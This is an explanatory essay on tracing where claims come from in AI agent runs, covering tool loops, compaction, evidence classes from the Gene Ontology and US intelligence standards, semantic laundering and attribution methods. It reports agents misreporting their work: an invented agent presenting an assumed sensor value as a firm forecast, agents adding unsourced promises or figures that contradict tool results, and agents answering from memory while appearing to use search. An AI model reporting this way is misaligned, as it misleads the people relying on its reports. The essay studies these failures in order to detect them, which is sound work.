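# Tracking where facts come from in the reasoning and tool use of AI agents

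## How an agent works and where its claims come from

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. People use agents to search the web, query databases, run code and write up what they find. The write-up usually mixes information the agent fetched, information another model produced, assumptions the agent made because it had nothing better, and conclusions it worked out itself. The agent tends to state all of these as fact, although how far a reader should rely on a sentence depends on which kind it is.

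### Two places a language model can get a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and generates more text. Software converts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as integers, and the network then produces new tokens one at a time. To do this, it uses only its weights, which are numbers set during training, and the text so far.

Parametric knowledge is what a language model can produce from its weights alone. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which comes from text that someone supplies with the question. For any current language model, the capital of Norway is parametric knowledge, but this morning's reading from a river gauge cannot be, because it did not exist when training ended.

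When a model states something from its weights, the statement doesn't identify the training documents it came from, and those documents are hard to find afterwards. Augenstein's group compared methods that trace a prediction to particular training examples with methods that trace it to particular neurons, and the two kinds of method explained the same predictions differently.

A language model's context window holds the text it is working with. The window's size is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Instructions, earlier messages, tool definitions, tool results and the model's own output all count toward this limit. Anthropic's current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, though accuracy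 and recall fall as the window fills.

The weights and the context can conflict, and the model does not always follow the context. In tests that Augenstein describes, doctored passages swayed language models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change over time. An agent that reports current data needs the opposite pattern. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since the same group found that such conflicts are rare in documents retrieved from real sources and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect.

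### The loop and the tool call

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the language model assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the arguments to run it with. The software, rather than the model, executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

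Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from fixed workflows, in which code sets the order of the steps beforehand. This matters for tracking sources because the designer of a workflow can write down in advance which data will feed which output, while with an agent nobody knows that until after the run.

In an invented example, a water authority asks an agent whether nitrate in a river will stay under a limit of 50 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The agent queries a monitoring database, which returns 44 for station A, 48 for station B, and an error for station C, which is offline. The agent finds last month's value for C, 55, assumes it still holds, and averages the three numbers to get 49. It then calls a forecasting model, which adds 2. The agent tells the authority only that nitrate will reach 51 mg/L, which is over the limit.

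The stored record of such a run is called its trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), says a trace includes instructions, search queries, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, intermediate claims, messages and final responses. In Codex, each item in the growing prompt has a type, so the result of a database query stays marked as tool output, and reasoning stays marked as reasoning.

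However, the marking applies only to whole items. The language model generates its last message as new text, and nothing links the figure 51 in it to the query for station A, the error from station C or the reasoning in which the agent settled on 55. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that a log can show what happened without showing whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. A patient reader could reconstruct the nitrate run by hand because it has only a few steps, but this becomes impractical with several hundred tool calls.

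### What happens when a run gets long

Every call lengthens the prompt, until it nearly fills the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, usually written by the language model, and the run continues from there. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how its coding agent does this, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs while discarding tool outputs that seem redundant. It warns that aggressive compaction can lose details that only later turn out to matter. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes settings that keep the most recent turns word for word. It also suggests a custom summarising prompt for cases where the default drops something a later turn needs, though the developer has to know what will be needed.

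A lighter method removes old tool results and keeps only a record that each call took place. Anthropic recommends this for results that the agent can fetch again. A live sensor reading may not qualify, since a second query returns a reading from a later time.

Agents also write notes to files outside the context window and read them back later, sometimes in another session. A lead agent can hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own context window. In the set-up Anthropic describes, a sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, which becomes another input for the lead agent.

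The nitrate run is far too short to need compaction, but it can illustrate what compaction could lose. A summary reading "A 44, B 48, C 55, mean 49" would have every number right but omit that station C was offline. An agent continuing from that summary would have no reason to treat the 55 differently from the 48.

The software can keep the full trace on disk while the language model continues from the summary. This helps an auditor, but it helps the agent only if something prompts it to look back. Even an auditor may be unable to read everything the model uses. According to Bolin, the compacted conversation in Codex includes an encrypted item that the language model continues to work from but that is unreadable to anyone inspecting the stored record.

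### Claims and their provenance

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and someone can check on its own. The agent's one-line answer contains two claims, that nitrate will reach 51 mg/L and that this is over the limit. The agent bases these on several other claims that the water authority never sees, including that nitrate at station C is currently 55.

Provenance is the record of what a claim or data item was made from, by what process and by whom. The term is much older than language models. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model for such records from the body that sets web standards, explains its use with a second-hand car. Where the car was designed and built, who shipped it, who drove it and where it went for servicing can all bear on whether it is a sensible purchase. Provenance plays the same part for information, in deciding whether to trust it and how to combine it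 with other sources. (In the W3C's vocabulary an "agent" is anything that bears responsibility for an activity or a thing, including a person or a company, so the word is much broader there.)

Written out, the provenance of the nitrate answer looks like this.

| Figure | How the agent came by it | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| 44 and 48 | Readings from stations A and B in the database | Observation: a measurement, or a record of one |
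| 55 | Last month's value at station C, taken as current | Assumption: taken as given, without evidence in the run |
| 49 | Mean of 44, 48 and 55 | Inference: derived from other claims |
| +2 | Output of the forecasting model | Model output: produced by a simulation, a statistical model or another language model |
| 51, over the limit | 49 plus 2, compared with 50 | Inference |

The authority sees only the last row, and the conclusion there depends on the weakest item in the table, the value of 55 assumed for station C from last month. Without that value, the mean of the two working stations is 46, the forecast is 48, and the river stays under the limit of 50. With station C included, the forecast exceeds the limit only if the station's value is above 52, so the conclusion depends on whether last month's value is a good guide to this month's.

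Leaving station C out also involves an assumption, because it gives the same result as if C read 46, the mean of the other two. That is hard to defend for a station that read 55 a month ago. An honest report would give 48 from the working stations and 51 if C has not changed since last month, and say that C is offline. The agent can write this only if it has kept track of the difference between the 55 and the 48 until the end of the run.

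### Why a correct answer does not show how the agent reached it

Suppose station C comes back online and turns out to have been at 55 all along. The agent's answer is then the same one it would have given with a full set of readings, so anyone grading only final answers would score the two runs the same, even though in one of them the agent guessed a value instead of measuring it. The next time a station fails, the guess may be wrong.

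Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how this affects automatic grading on a simulated customer-support desk. A script produces correct runs, and a program then introduces a single fault into copies of them. Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged, as when the agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check. A 14-billion-parameter language model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault type. It flagged the correct originals at the same rate, because its input was identical in both cases. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

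Even with access to the steps, the judge missed some faults. Another fault type adds an invented promise to the reply, a claim with no source anywhere in the run. The test used four such promises. The step-by-step judge always caught one of them, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. These are artificial faults in one small environment, and larger language models may well do better. Still, checking whether the agent followed the right steps does not establish whether each sentence of the reply has a source.

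Similar gaps appear in runs that nobody tampered with. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by three language models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes violated procedure in some way. That count includes broken company policies and disregarded customer wishes as well as problems with sources, and a language model made most of the judgements. One of the checks looks for an error that a benchmark scoring only task completion misses, which is an agent giving the customer a price, date or confirmation number that doesn't match what its tools returned.

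An agent can search, find nothing useful and still answer correctly from parametric knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests of language models without any tools on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions. The best-scoring model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. An agent with search tools could therefore answer those questions from memory, though the result does not prove that it does.

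In the search histories of every language model tested, more than half of the queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. When a search found evidence for the right answer, the agent used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. On new questions about obscure facts from the preceding 90 days, accuracy without tools fell below 2%, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp.

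*DeepStress* (2026) examines the same problem by feeding agents false documents. Even when every relevant document was wrong, agents answered many questions correctly on HotpotQA, an older question set, so those answers cannot have come from what the agents read. The study recommends against using HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without also testing the language model on the questions alone. It treats BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, as a set on which agents cannot rely on memory, but this is hard to reconcile with the tool-free scores in *LiveBrowseComp*.

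A run of correct forecasts would therefore not be enough to show the water authority that the agent's figures come from measurements of the river. This raises two questions. The first is whether an agent can keep its observations, model outputs, assumptions and inferences separate over many steps. It might do this in the account it gives when asked, in signals inside the language model, or in records kept by the surrounding software. The second is what a pipeline, meaning the whole chain of agents, tools and checks between the database and the reader, would need to preserve those distinctions through to the final report.

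## Observation, model output, assumption and inference

An agent needs a way to decide whether each claim is an observation, a model output, an assumption or an inference. This was simple in the nitrate example because each figure fitted one kind. Data from real projects is often harder to sort.

### The four kinds, and testimony

Whether a claim is an observation, a model output, an assumption or an inference depends on how the agent got it in a particular run, not on whether it is true. "Nitrate at station C is 55" is an observation if the agent read it from the sensor today, a model output if a forecasting program produced it, and an assumption if the agent carried it over from last month.

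An observation comes from a measurement or a record of one. A model output comes from a simulation, a statistical model or another language model. An assumption is a claim the agent accepts without evidence in the run, and an inference is a claim it derives from other claims.

Agents also rely on testimony, which is a statement read in a source or received from a user without seeing the evidence behind it. If a newspaper article gives the nitrate level at station B as 48, the agent can observe that the article contains this figure, but any claim the agent makes about the river depends on whoever wrote the article.

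Parametric knowledge counts as an assumption here, not as a separate kind. When the agent uses a statement from its language model's weights as a premise, the run contains no evidence for that statement, even if it is almost certainly true. The same statement would be a model output if the agent got it by asking a second language model, and testimony if the agent found it in a book.

To separate observations from other values, it helps to ask whether a value would have been different if the thing it describes had been different. The sensor at station B would have given a higher reading if the water had contained more nitrate. But the 55 that the agent carried over for station C would have stayed the same even if the water there had changed since last month.

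### Hard cases

Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate based on other data. Suppose the water authority's database automatically fills gaps with the average of the neighbouring stations. A query for station C would return 46, in the same column and format as the real readings. That 46 is a model output, even though the agent got it from a database of measurements, because the query would return 46 whatever the water at station C contained. The agent can know this only if the database marks which values are estimates.

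Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a real dataset with this problem. Kosmos is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research question, then analyses the data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. One of its datasets listed protein levels in neurons from people with Alzheimer's disease. The scientists who prepared it had imputed missing values and used a program to place the samples along "pseudotime", an estimated order in time. The description they gave Kosmos lists pseudotime next to age at death and does not mention the imputation. Kosmos reported that the decline of one group of proteins sped up after a pseudotime of 0.5754. Five repeat analyses all supported this, but they used the same pseudotime values, so they could not have revealed a mistake in the ordering.

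Character recognition software turns a picture of a page into text. Although the software is a statistical model, it works like a sensor pointed at the page, because if the page had shown 43 instead of 48, it would normally have returned 43. It is therefore reasonable to treat the result as an observation of what the page contains rather than as a model output, as long as the record includes the recognition step and someone can go back to the image. This is no longer reasonable when a digit is illegible and the software guesses it from the surrounding text, because the guess doesn't depend on the digit. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on 102 articles about a weather pattern and avoided this problem by checking beforehand that every file already contained machine-readable text.

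Almost every instrument depends on some theory. Many nitrate sensors measure how much ultraviolet light the water absorbs and use a calibration to convert this to a concentration. If every reading converted this way counted as an inference, hardly any observations would be left. A workable rule is to count the calibrated reading as observed and anything beyond it as inferred.

In one Kosmos project, the researchers wanted to find proteins that cause scarring of the heart muscle, "with T1 as a proxy". T1 is a property of tissue that magnetic resonance scanners measure. A T1 value is an observation, but a claim about scarring also depends on the assumption that T1 tracks scarring. Mitchener and colleagues summarise the result without mentioning T1, as evidence that high levels of one protein "may causally reduce myocardial fibrosis".

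A deterministic calculation, such as taking a mean, always gives the same output for the same inputs, but its result is still an inference because the agent derived it from other claims. A correct calculation neither adds nor removes uncertainty, so the mean of 49 is no better grounded than the assumed 55 that went into it. The calculation can also be wrong, especially when the agent wrote the code for it. In a project on solar cells, Kosmos miscalculated a performance measure called the fill factor from the raw data. The scientists then told it to use the values in their summary table whenever these differed from values calculated from the raw data, unless it could identify and justify the cause.

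A user can tell the agent a fact, which is testimony, or tell it to proceed as if something were true, which is the user's assumption. The user presumably knows that an assumption is uncertain, but may be confidently mistaken about a fact they report. The Kosmos team told expert evaluators in their instructions that one group had six mice. Elsewhere their paper gives five, which fits the total of 17 mice in three groups. Anyone with the dataset could count the mice and replace the testimony with an observation.

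A published claim is also testimony if the agent has read only the sentence that states it. If the paper includes the measurements, the agent can read them as a record and treat what they show as an observation. Biologists who maintain databases have had to make this distinction for years.

### Two classifications already in use

The Gene Ontology is a public database of what genes do. Each annotation in it links a gene's product, often a protein, to a function, a biological process or a place in the cell. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Introduction to GO annotations*, every annotation needs a reference and an evidence code. The code gives the type of evidence and shows whether an expert reviewed it.

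The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six categories: experimental evidence, phylogenetic evidence, computational evidence, author statements, curatorial statements and automatically generated annotations. An experimental code means the cited paper presents results from physical tests on the gene or its product. The curator, the expert who reads the paper and enters the annotation, therefore has to find the actual results in that paper.

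If the paper states a fact and cites another paper for it, the curator can use the code for a traceable author statement. The consortium's page *Traceable Author Statement (TAS)* warns that authors often cite experiments on other organisms, so the cited paper may contain no experiment on the gene in the organism under discussion. It recommends finding the original experiment and annotating from that if time allows. A statement with neither results nor a citation gets a different code, described in *Non-traceable Author Statement (NAS)*. Until 2006, curators could also use the traceable code for textbook facts that "everybody" knows. The consortium ended this because such facts can't be traced to a source, and a language model's parametric knowledge has the same problem.

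Curators mark their own inferences with a separate code and must list the annotations that each inference rests on. In an example from the consortium's *Inferred by Curator (IC)*, a paper provides evidence that the yeast gene UGA3 encodes a protein that helps to control transcription, the copying of genes into RNA. The curator infers that the protein is in the nucleus, and enters the identifier of the transcription annotation as the premise. The curator separates multiple premises with commas if the inference needs all of them, or with vertical bars if any one would be enough.

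Two further rules limit the build-up of weak evidence. *Manual annotations that require more than one source of functional data* (2011) forbids using a curator's inference as a premise for another curator's inference. *Gene Ontology annotations Inferred by Curator (IC)* (2016) requires a special reference for an inference if at least one premise rests on sequence similarity, so users can see that the evidence was indirect.

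The inference in the UGA3 entry also depends on the general premise that proteins of this type work in the nucleus. The curator knows this premise but does not enter it. The Gene Ontology has no code for assumptions.

Assumptions are central to the rules for US intelligence analysts. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) traces these rules to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress then required evaluations of how analysts express uncertainty. The resulting directive, ICD 203, dates from 2007, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) revised it in 2015.

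ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to distinguish intelligence information from their assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgments as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". Analysts should explicitly state any assumption that is the "linchpin of an argument" or bridges a key gap in the information, but they do not have to list every assumption. For each one that meets this test, they should explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgment.

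The conclusion depends on the value of 55 for station C, which fills a gap in the data. An agent that followed the directive would state that the value is an assumption, give the forecast without it, and say that a new reading of 52 or less at station C would reverse the conclusion.

| Kind of claim | Gene Ontology Consortium | ODNI |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Experimental codes | Underlying intelligence information |
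| Model output | Computational and electronic codes | No separate class |
| Testimony | Traceable or non-traceable author statement | Underlying intelligence information, with a description of the source |
| Assumption | No code | Assumption |
| Inference | Inferred by Curator | Judgment |

The fit is only approximate. For example, phylogenetic codes fall between model output and inference, because curators derive the annotations from experiments on related genes using an explicit model of evolution. Still, each scheme covers a gap in the other. ICD 203 puts a satellite image and an informant's story in the same class, and leaves the distinction to the description of sources. The Gene Ontology has many codes for different kinds of evidence, but none for a curator's assumptions.

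Some work on AI-written science has proposed similar rules. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tests reports in which interpretation may appear only in blocks labelled "AI-Interpretation" and no new numbers may appear outside them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that literature reviews distinguish at least nine things, including reported observations, the authors' hypotheses and conclusions that the reviewing system generated itself. The first paper's two-way division is easier to enforce, but it would not separate a measured 48 from an imputed 46, since both would appear outside the labelled blocks.

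### Semantic laundering

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that common agent software erases the difference between kinds of information when a tool returns its result. Its main example is ReAct, a standard pattern in which a language model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The software treats whatever a tool returns as an observation, so a database result reaches the agent in the same form as the output of a second language model given a prompt such as "assess the risk of this task".

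They define the warrant of a claim, meaning what makes it acceptable as knowledge, as a pair (O, I), where O is the observations that ground the claim and I is the admissible inference rules that lead from those observations to the claim. A step increases warrant only if it adds new observations or new validated rules, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Passing a claim through a tool does not by itself add either. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly warranted claim goes through a tool or another interface and comes out with strong warrant, although no new observations or validated rules were added.

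The central result is what they call the theorem of inevitable self-licensing. It has three premises:

1. The agent's statements and the tools' results belong to the same type of proposition, and the software treats them as interchangeable.
2. The software accepts the result of any tool call as an observation, regardless of what kind of tool produced it.
3. The software assigns each proposition a status (assertive, conditional or refusal), and statements that a language model generated may influence this assignment.

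Circular justification is inevitable under these premises. For example, suppose the agent has claimed that station C is still at about 55, and calls a "hydrology expert" tool to check. The tool passes the claim to a second language model, which replies that nitrate rarely changes much in a month. The software records this reply as an observation (second premise), and the reply can then raise the original claim's status from conditional to assertive (third premise). But the reply is the same type of proposition as the claim it strengthened (first premise). The agent can now present the 55 as confirmed, although nobody has taken a new reading from the river.

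The paper contains no experiments. Romanchuk and Bondar call the result "architectural, not empirical", and it does not indicate how often laundering happens or how much harm it does. The word "inevitable" is too strong, because the third premise only requires that generated statements *may* influence a claim's status. The proof therefore shows only that a loop can form. An agent that only queries sensors could run on the same software without forming a loop. The last step of the proof also assumes that the two language models are the same kind of process. This assumption is not among the three premises and, as the next part discusses, is not always true.

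To prevent this loop, they sort tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, return states of the world. Computation tools, such as those that sort or filter, transform existing observations deterministically. Results from both classes can serve as observations. Generators, such as language models, produce new propositions, which cannot serve as observations. The loop cannot form if the software labels generators and keeps their results out of the set of observations.

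A label on the tool would not catch every case, though. The water authority's database would count as an observer, so its imputed value of 46 would pass as an observation. The tool that calculated the mean of 49 would count as a computation tool, although one of its inputs was an assumption. To catch these cases, the software would have to label each value and carry the labels from a calculation's inputs to its result.

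### When another model's output is evidence

In the code that Romanchuk and Bondar recommend, the output of a generator is weak no matter how good the generator is. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, would disagree. People trust a thermometer because its errors are small and known, even if they can't explain how it works. If someone has measured how often a language model is right about a certain kind of question, its answers to such questions should also count as evidence.

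Bayes' rule gives the amount. The odds that a claim is true, after a language model has confirmed it, are

odds after = odds before × (chance of confirmation if the claim is true ÷ chance of confirmation if it is false)

Suppose the language model confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its confirmation then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 90/20, or 4.5, so a claim that was 50% likely to be true becomes about 82% likely. If the model confirms true and false claims equally often, this ratio is 1 and its confirmation doesn't change the odds.

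Mohammadi's automatic judge was in that position when it had only the customer's request and the final reply. The same language model reliably judged whether the agent had followed the right steps once it had the full run and instructions to check each step, so the improvement came from the evidence and instructions.

The reliabilist is therefore right that a generated statement can be strong evidence, but it is still not an observation. Suppose records show that the hydrology expert is right 90% of the time when it predicts that nitrate will stay about the same for a month. This would be a good reason to take the 55 seriously, but the expert would make the same prediction whatever the river contained today. A report can label the 55 as a model output and give its known error rate.

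The error rate also has to be measured on similar questions, by people who can recognise the errors. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which language models helped create new terms for the Gene Ontology. Some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed.

The Gene Ontology already separates the kind of evidence behind an annotation from the annotation's reliability. An earlier version of its guide, *Guide to GO Evidence Codes*, warns that the codes do not measure the quality of an annotation, because methods with the same code can differ in reliability. The Gene Ontology Consortium also accepts many automatic annotations. Of about 108,000 annotations for RNA molecules that do not encode proteins, Aleksander and colleagues count around 90,000 as computationally inferred and only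 13,000 as manual annotations with direct experimental support. But the consortium leaves out gene functions that newer AI methods predict from sequences, on the reliabilist ground that these predictions are not yet precise enough.

A second language model may also have information that the first one lacks. If the hydrology expert can read a private sensor near station C, its answer may contain a new observation, which increases warrant by Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition. Al Kalbani and colleagues found large differences of this sort when they asked five AI tools to find the articles in their set of 102. The best tool found 42, and the other four found 15 more, for a total of 57. The best tool found 82 once it could use a university library's subscriptions.

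Such an answer is hard to use without its evidence. One of the five tools, Gemini Deep Research, reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16. The researchers could not check the other 19 and did not count them as found. An agent could apply the same rule to a second system's answer, treating it as a model output and accepting an observation from it only where it comes with a record that the agent can open.

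### How accurate each kind of claim was in Kosmos

The Kosmos study shows why readers need to know which kind of claim they are reading. Every statement in a Kosmos report cites either a publication or a notebook containing analysis code. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them into data analysis, literature review and interpretation (also called synthesis). Expert scientists then judged whether each statement was supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited for it.

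The experts checked each type of statement differently. For data analysis, they tried to reproduce the result with their own analysis. For literature review, they looked for support in published work. For synthesis, they assumed the surrounding results were correct and judged only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from them.

| Type of statement | Supported | Matching count | 95% interval |
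|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

(The counts are whole numbers that fit the published percentages, and the intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from those counts.)

A reader who knew only the overall figure of 79.4% would trust the synthesis statements too much. One of the refuted statements concerned the fats in mouse brains. The share of one type of fat was 0.3100 in mice that had cooled down and 0.2999 in mice kept warm. The control group, at 0.3063, did not differ from either. Kosmos interpreted the difference as part of a mechanism for adapting to cold. The expert took the numbers as given but considered them too weak for this interpretation, partly because the control group fell between the other two. A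 citation could have led a reader to the right numbers without showing that they were too weak to support the conclusion.

The sample is small, particularly for synthesis, where changing the verdict on one statement would move the result by five percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 1 in 50 that a gap as large as the one between data analysis and synthesis would arise by chance, and about 1 in 10 for the gap between literature review and synthesis. Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but the statements came from only three reports and may share errors.

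The experts also judged each type of statement by a different standard, which may explain part of the gap. The standard for synthesis was lenient in one respect, because the experts assumed that the results behind each statement were correct. When an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, so some of the figures describe clarified versions of what Kosmos wrote.

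Later figures are higher but cover fewer kinds of statement. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), language models explained their guesses about who or what had written a set of peer reviews. One of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, then checked factual claims from the explanations with Google Search and labelled 95.9% of 5,414 assessable claims as supported. These claims could be looked up, so the closest figure for Kosmos is the 82.1% for literature review. The check left out remarks about the text and speculation about its writer, which made up most of the explanations. Argon had also written some of the explanations itself, which is close to the loop in Romanchuk and Bondar's proof, although the search results gave it outside evidence.

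The nearest later evidence on synthesis comes from Al Kalbani and colleagues, who gave three AI tools all 102 articles and had each write a review. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which review, found the reviews largely accurate but saw little insight. The tools did worse at judging how important the weather pattern was to each article. All three recognised the 18 articles that dealt with it substantially, but they also classed as substantial between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing.

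## What influenced a claim and what supports it

Kosmos cited a source for every statement, but experts still refuted many of its interpretive statements. A citation suggests that the source gives a reason to believe the statement and that the agent got the statement from that source. Either can be true without the other. Evidence supports a claim if it gives a reason to believe the claim, and an input influences an output if the output would have been different without that input.

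### Four combinations

In the simplest case, a source both influences a claim and supports it. The agent reads 48 from the sensor at station B and reports 48. The reading is a good reason to believe the figure, and a different reading would have led to a different figure. Much of the text in an agent's context window does neither, such as the office hours on a web page that the agent opened for something else.

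An input can also influence a claim without supporting it. Suppose the agent's memory contains a false note that station C also broke down last spring, and the note prompts the agent to look up last month's value and use it as today's. Without the note, the agent might have left station C out. But a breakdown last spring, real or not, is not evidence that nitrate is at 55 today.

Cited sources often support a claim without having influenced it. For example, an agent might use its parametric knowledge to write that fertiliser is a major source of nitrate in rivers, then find a page that agrees and cite it. The page is a good reason to believe the claim, but the agent would have written the same sentence without it.

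### Nine relations in a run

Wang and colleagues describe a run as a graph. Each node is either an item with content, such as a reading, document or claim, or a step, such as a tool call. The nodes are connected by nine kinds of link, grouped into four families.

| Family | Relation | When it holds | In the nitrate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | One content, taken as given, is reason enough to believe another | The reading of 48 supports "station B is at 48" |
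| | Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true | A new reading of 43 at station C contradicts "station C is at 55" |
| | Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes an item unusable, though its record stays | The new reading rules out further use of the 55 |
| Content derivation | Derive | One content is a transformation of another | The agent derives 49 from 44, 48 and 55 |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | A step would not have happened without the item | The error from station C triggers the search for last month's value |
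| | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without the item | The call to the forecasting model depends on the 49 |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The software supplied an item to a step | The last step receives the whole prompt |
| | Generate | A step produced an item | The database query generates the 44 |
| | Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | The agent overwrites its note on station C |

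The families of links differ in how they can be established. A person can judge support by comparing the content of two items, without knowing anything about the run. A gauge reading supports a claim about the river even if no agent ever fetched the reading. Establishing causal dependence usually requires rerunning the step without the item. Most procedural links can be read directly from the log.

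Confusing the families leads to predictable mistakes. A step may receive ten passages and depend on only one, so a log of what the software supplied would include nine that did not matter. A claim can also come from a source that does not support it, as it would if the agent misplaced a decimal point and reported the mean of the three readings as 4.9. The two causal relations are separate because they call for different safeguards. A rule that blocks a tool call controls whether the step happens, while a check for untrusted data controls what goes into it.

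Because the definition of support takes an item's content as given, a false item can support a claim. For example, a memory note saying that nitrate at station C never changes would support the 55, even though the note is false. Once better evidence turns up, the graph records that the note is false separately, as a contradiction and an invalidation. The definition also needs a threshold for "reason enough", and Wang and colleagues warn that annotators who do not fix one in advance will not get reproducible results.

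### Instrumented, inferred and declared records

A link in such a graph is only as reliable as the method used to record it. The software writes instrumented records during the run, and anyone can reproduce them from the log. A person or a language model makes inferred records afterwards, by judging contents or rerunning a step. Declared records are the agent's own statements about its sources, including its citations, and Wang and colleagues consider them the weakest.

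Use and Generate are always instrumented. Depend-on is always inferred, because logs don't record what would have happened otherwise. Support is either inferred by a judge or declared by the agent. Comparing the two versions reveals citation errors, where the agent cites a source that the judge finds doesn't support the claim, and attribution gaps, where the agent doesn't cite a source that does support it.

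A stated rationale counts as declared even when it comes from the agent's private reasoning. Suppose the log contains the sentence "I will use last month's value because nitrate changes slowly here." The log shows that the language model produced this sentence, but not that slow change was the reason for the 55, because the sentence is itself generated text and not a measurement of the computation behind the figure. Similarly, a log can show that a sub-agent sent a message, but the claim that the message caused the error is an inference about what would have happened without it.

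### The counterfactual test

Testing for influence means changing an input and seeing whether the output changes:

1. Save the run, and choose one input and one statement in the output.
2. Remove the input or replace it with a different value, everywhere the language model could read it.
3. Run the language model again with everything else the same, including the saved results of other tool calls.
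4. Compare the new statement with the old one.
5. Rerun without the edit as well, to see how often the statement changes anyway.

In the nitrate run, someone could replace station B's reading of 48 with 57. The mean would rise to 52 and the forecast to 54. If the agent reports 54, the reading influenced its answer. If it still reports 51, the figure came from somewhere else, perhaps an old note.

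Changing a fact in a source to test whether a model used it can mislead if the original fact remains elsewhere in the source. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date in the passages given to a language model and asked the same question again. At first they left the passage titles unchanged, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the date as 2029 in its text. The model could still read the original date in the title, which roughly doubled the number of answers that seemed to come from memory.

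With many inputs, testing each one separately becomes expensive. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead removed random halves of the context. Their method keeps the original response fixed and measures its probability *p* each time, then fits

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the context's first sentence is included and 0 if it is left out, and so on for all *n* sentences. The weight *w*₁ is that sentence's score. A weight of 2 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by about 7.4. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which is why 32 reruns were enough for an example with 98 sentences. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and a smaller test used Llama-3-70B.

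Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that the method can miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier one in the same response. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source for the age, because the birth year stays in the response during the reruns. The same problem would arise if an agent listed 44, 48 and 55 before writing their average, 49. Each statement would need its own test, and someone would then have to link the results.

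Later methods changed how much computation attribution takes or how detailed it is. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each passage in turn, TracLLM searches long contexts for the passages that affected the output, and TokenShapley scores individual tokens. All of them work less well when the same fact is available twice.

### When the fact is also in the weights

Suppose a passage says that Oslo is the capital of Norway, and a language model answers "Oslo" both with and without the passage. The model may never have used the passage, or it may have used it but also been able to answer from its weights. The second case is called overdetermination, which means that two causes are each sufficient, so removing one doesn't change the answer. If two passages contain the same fact, a tester can remove both, but editing the prompt can't remove the copy in the weights.

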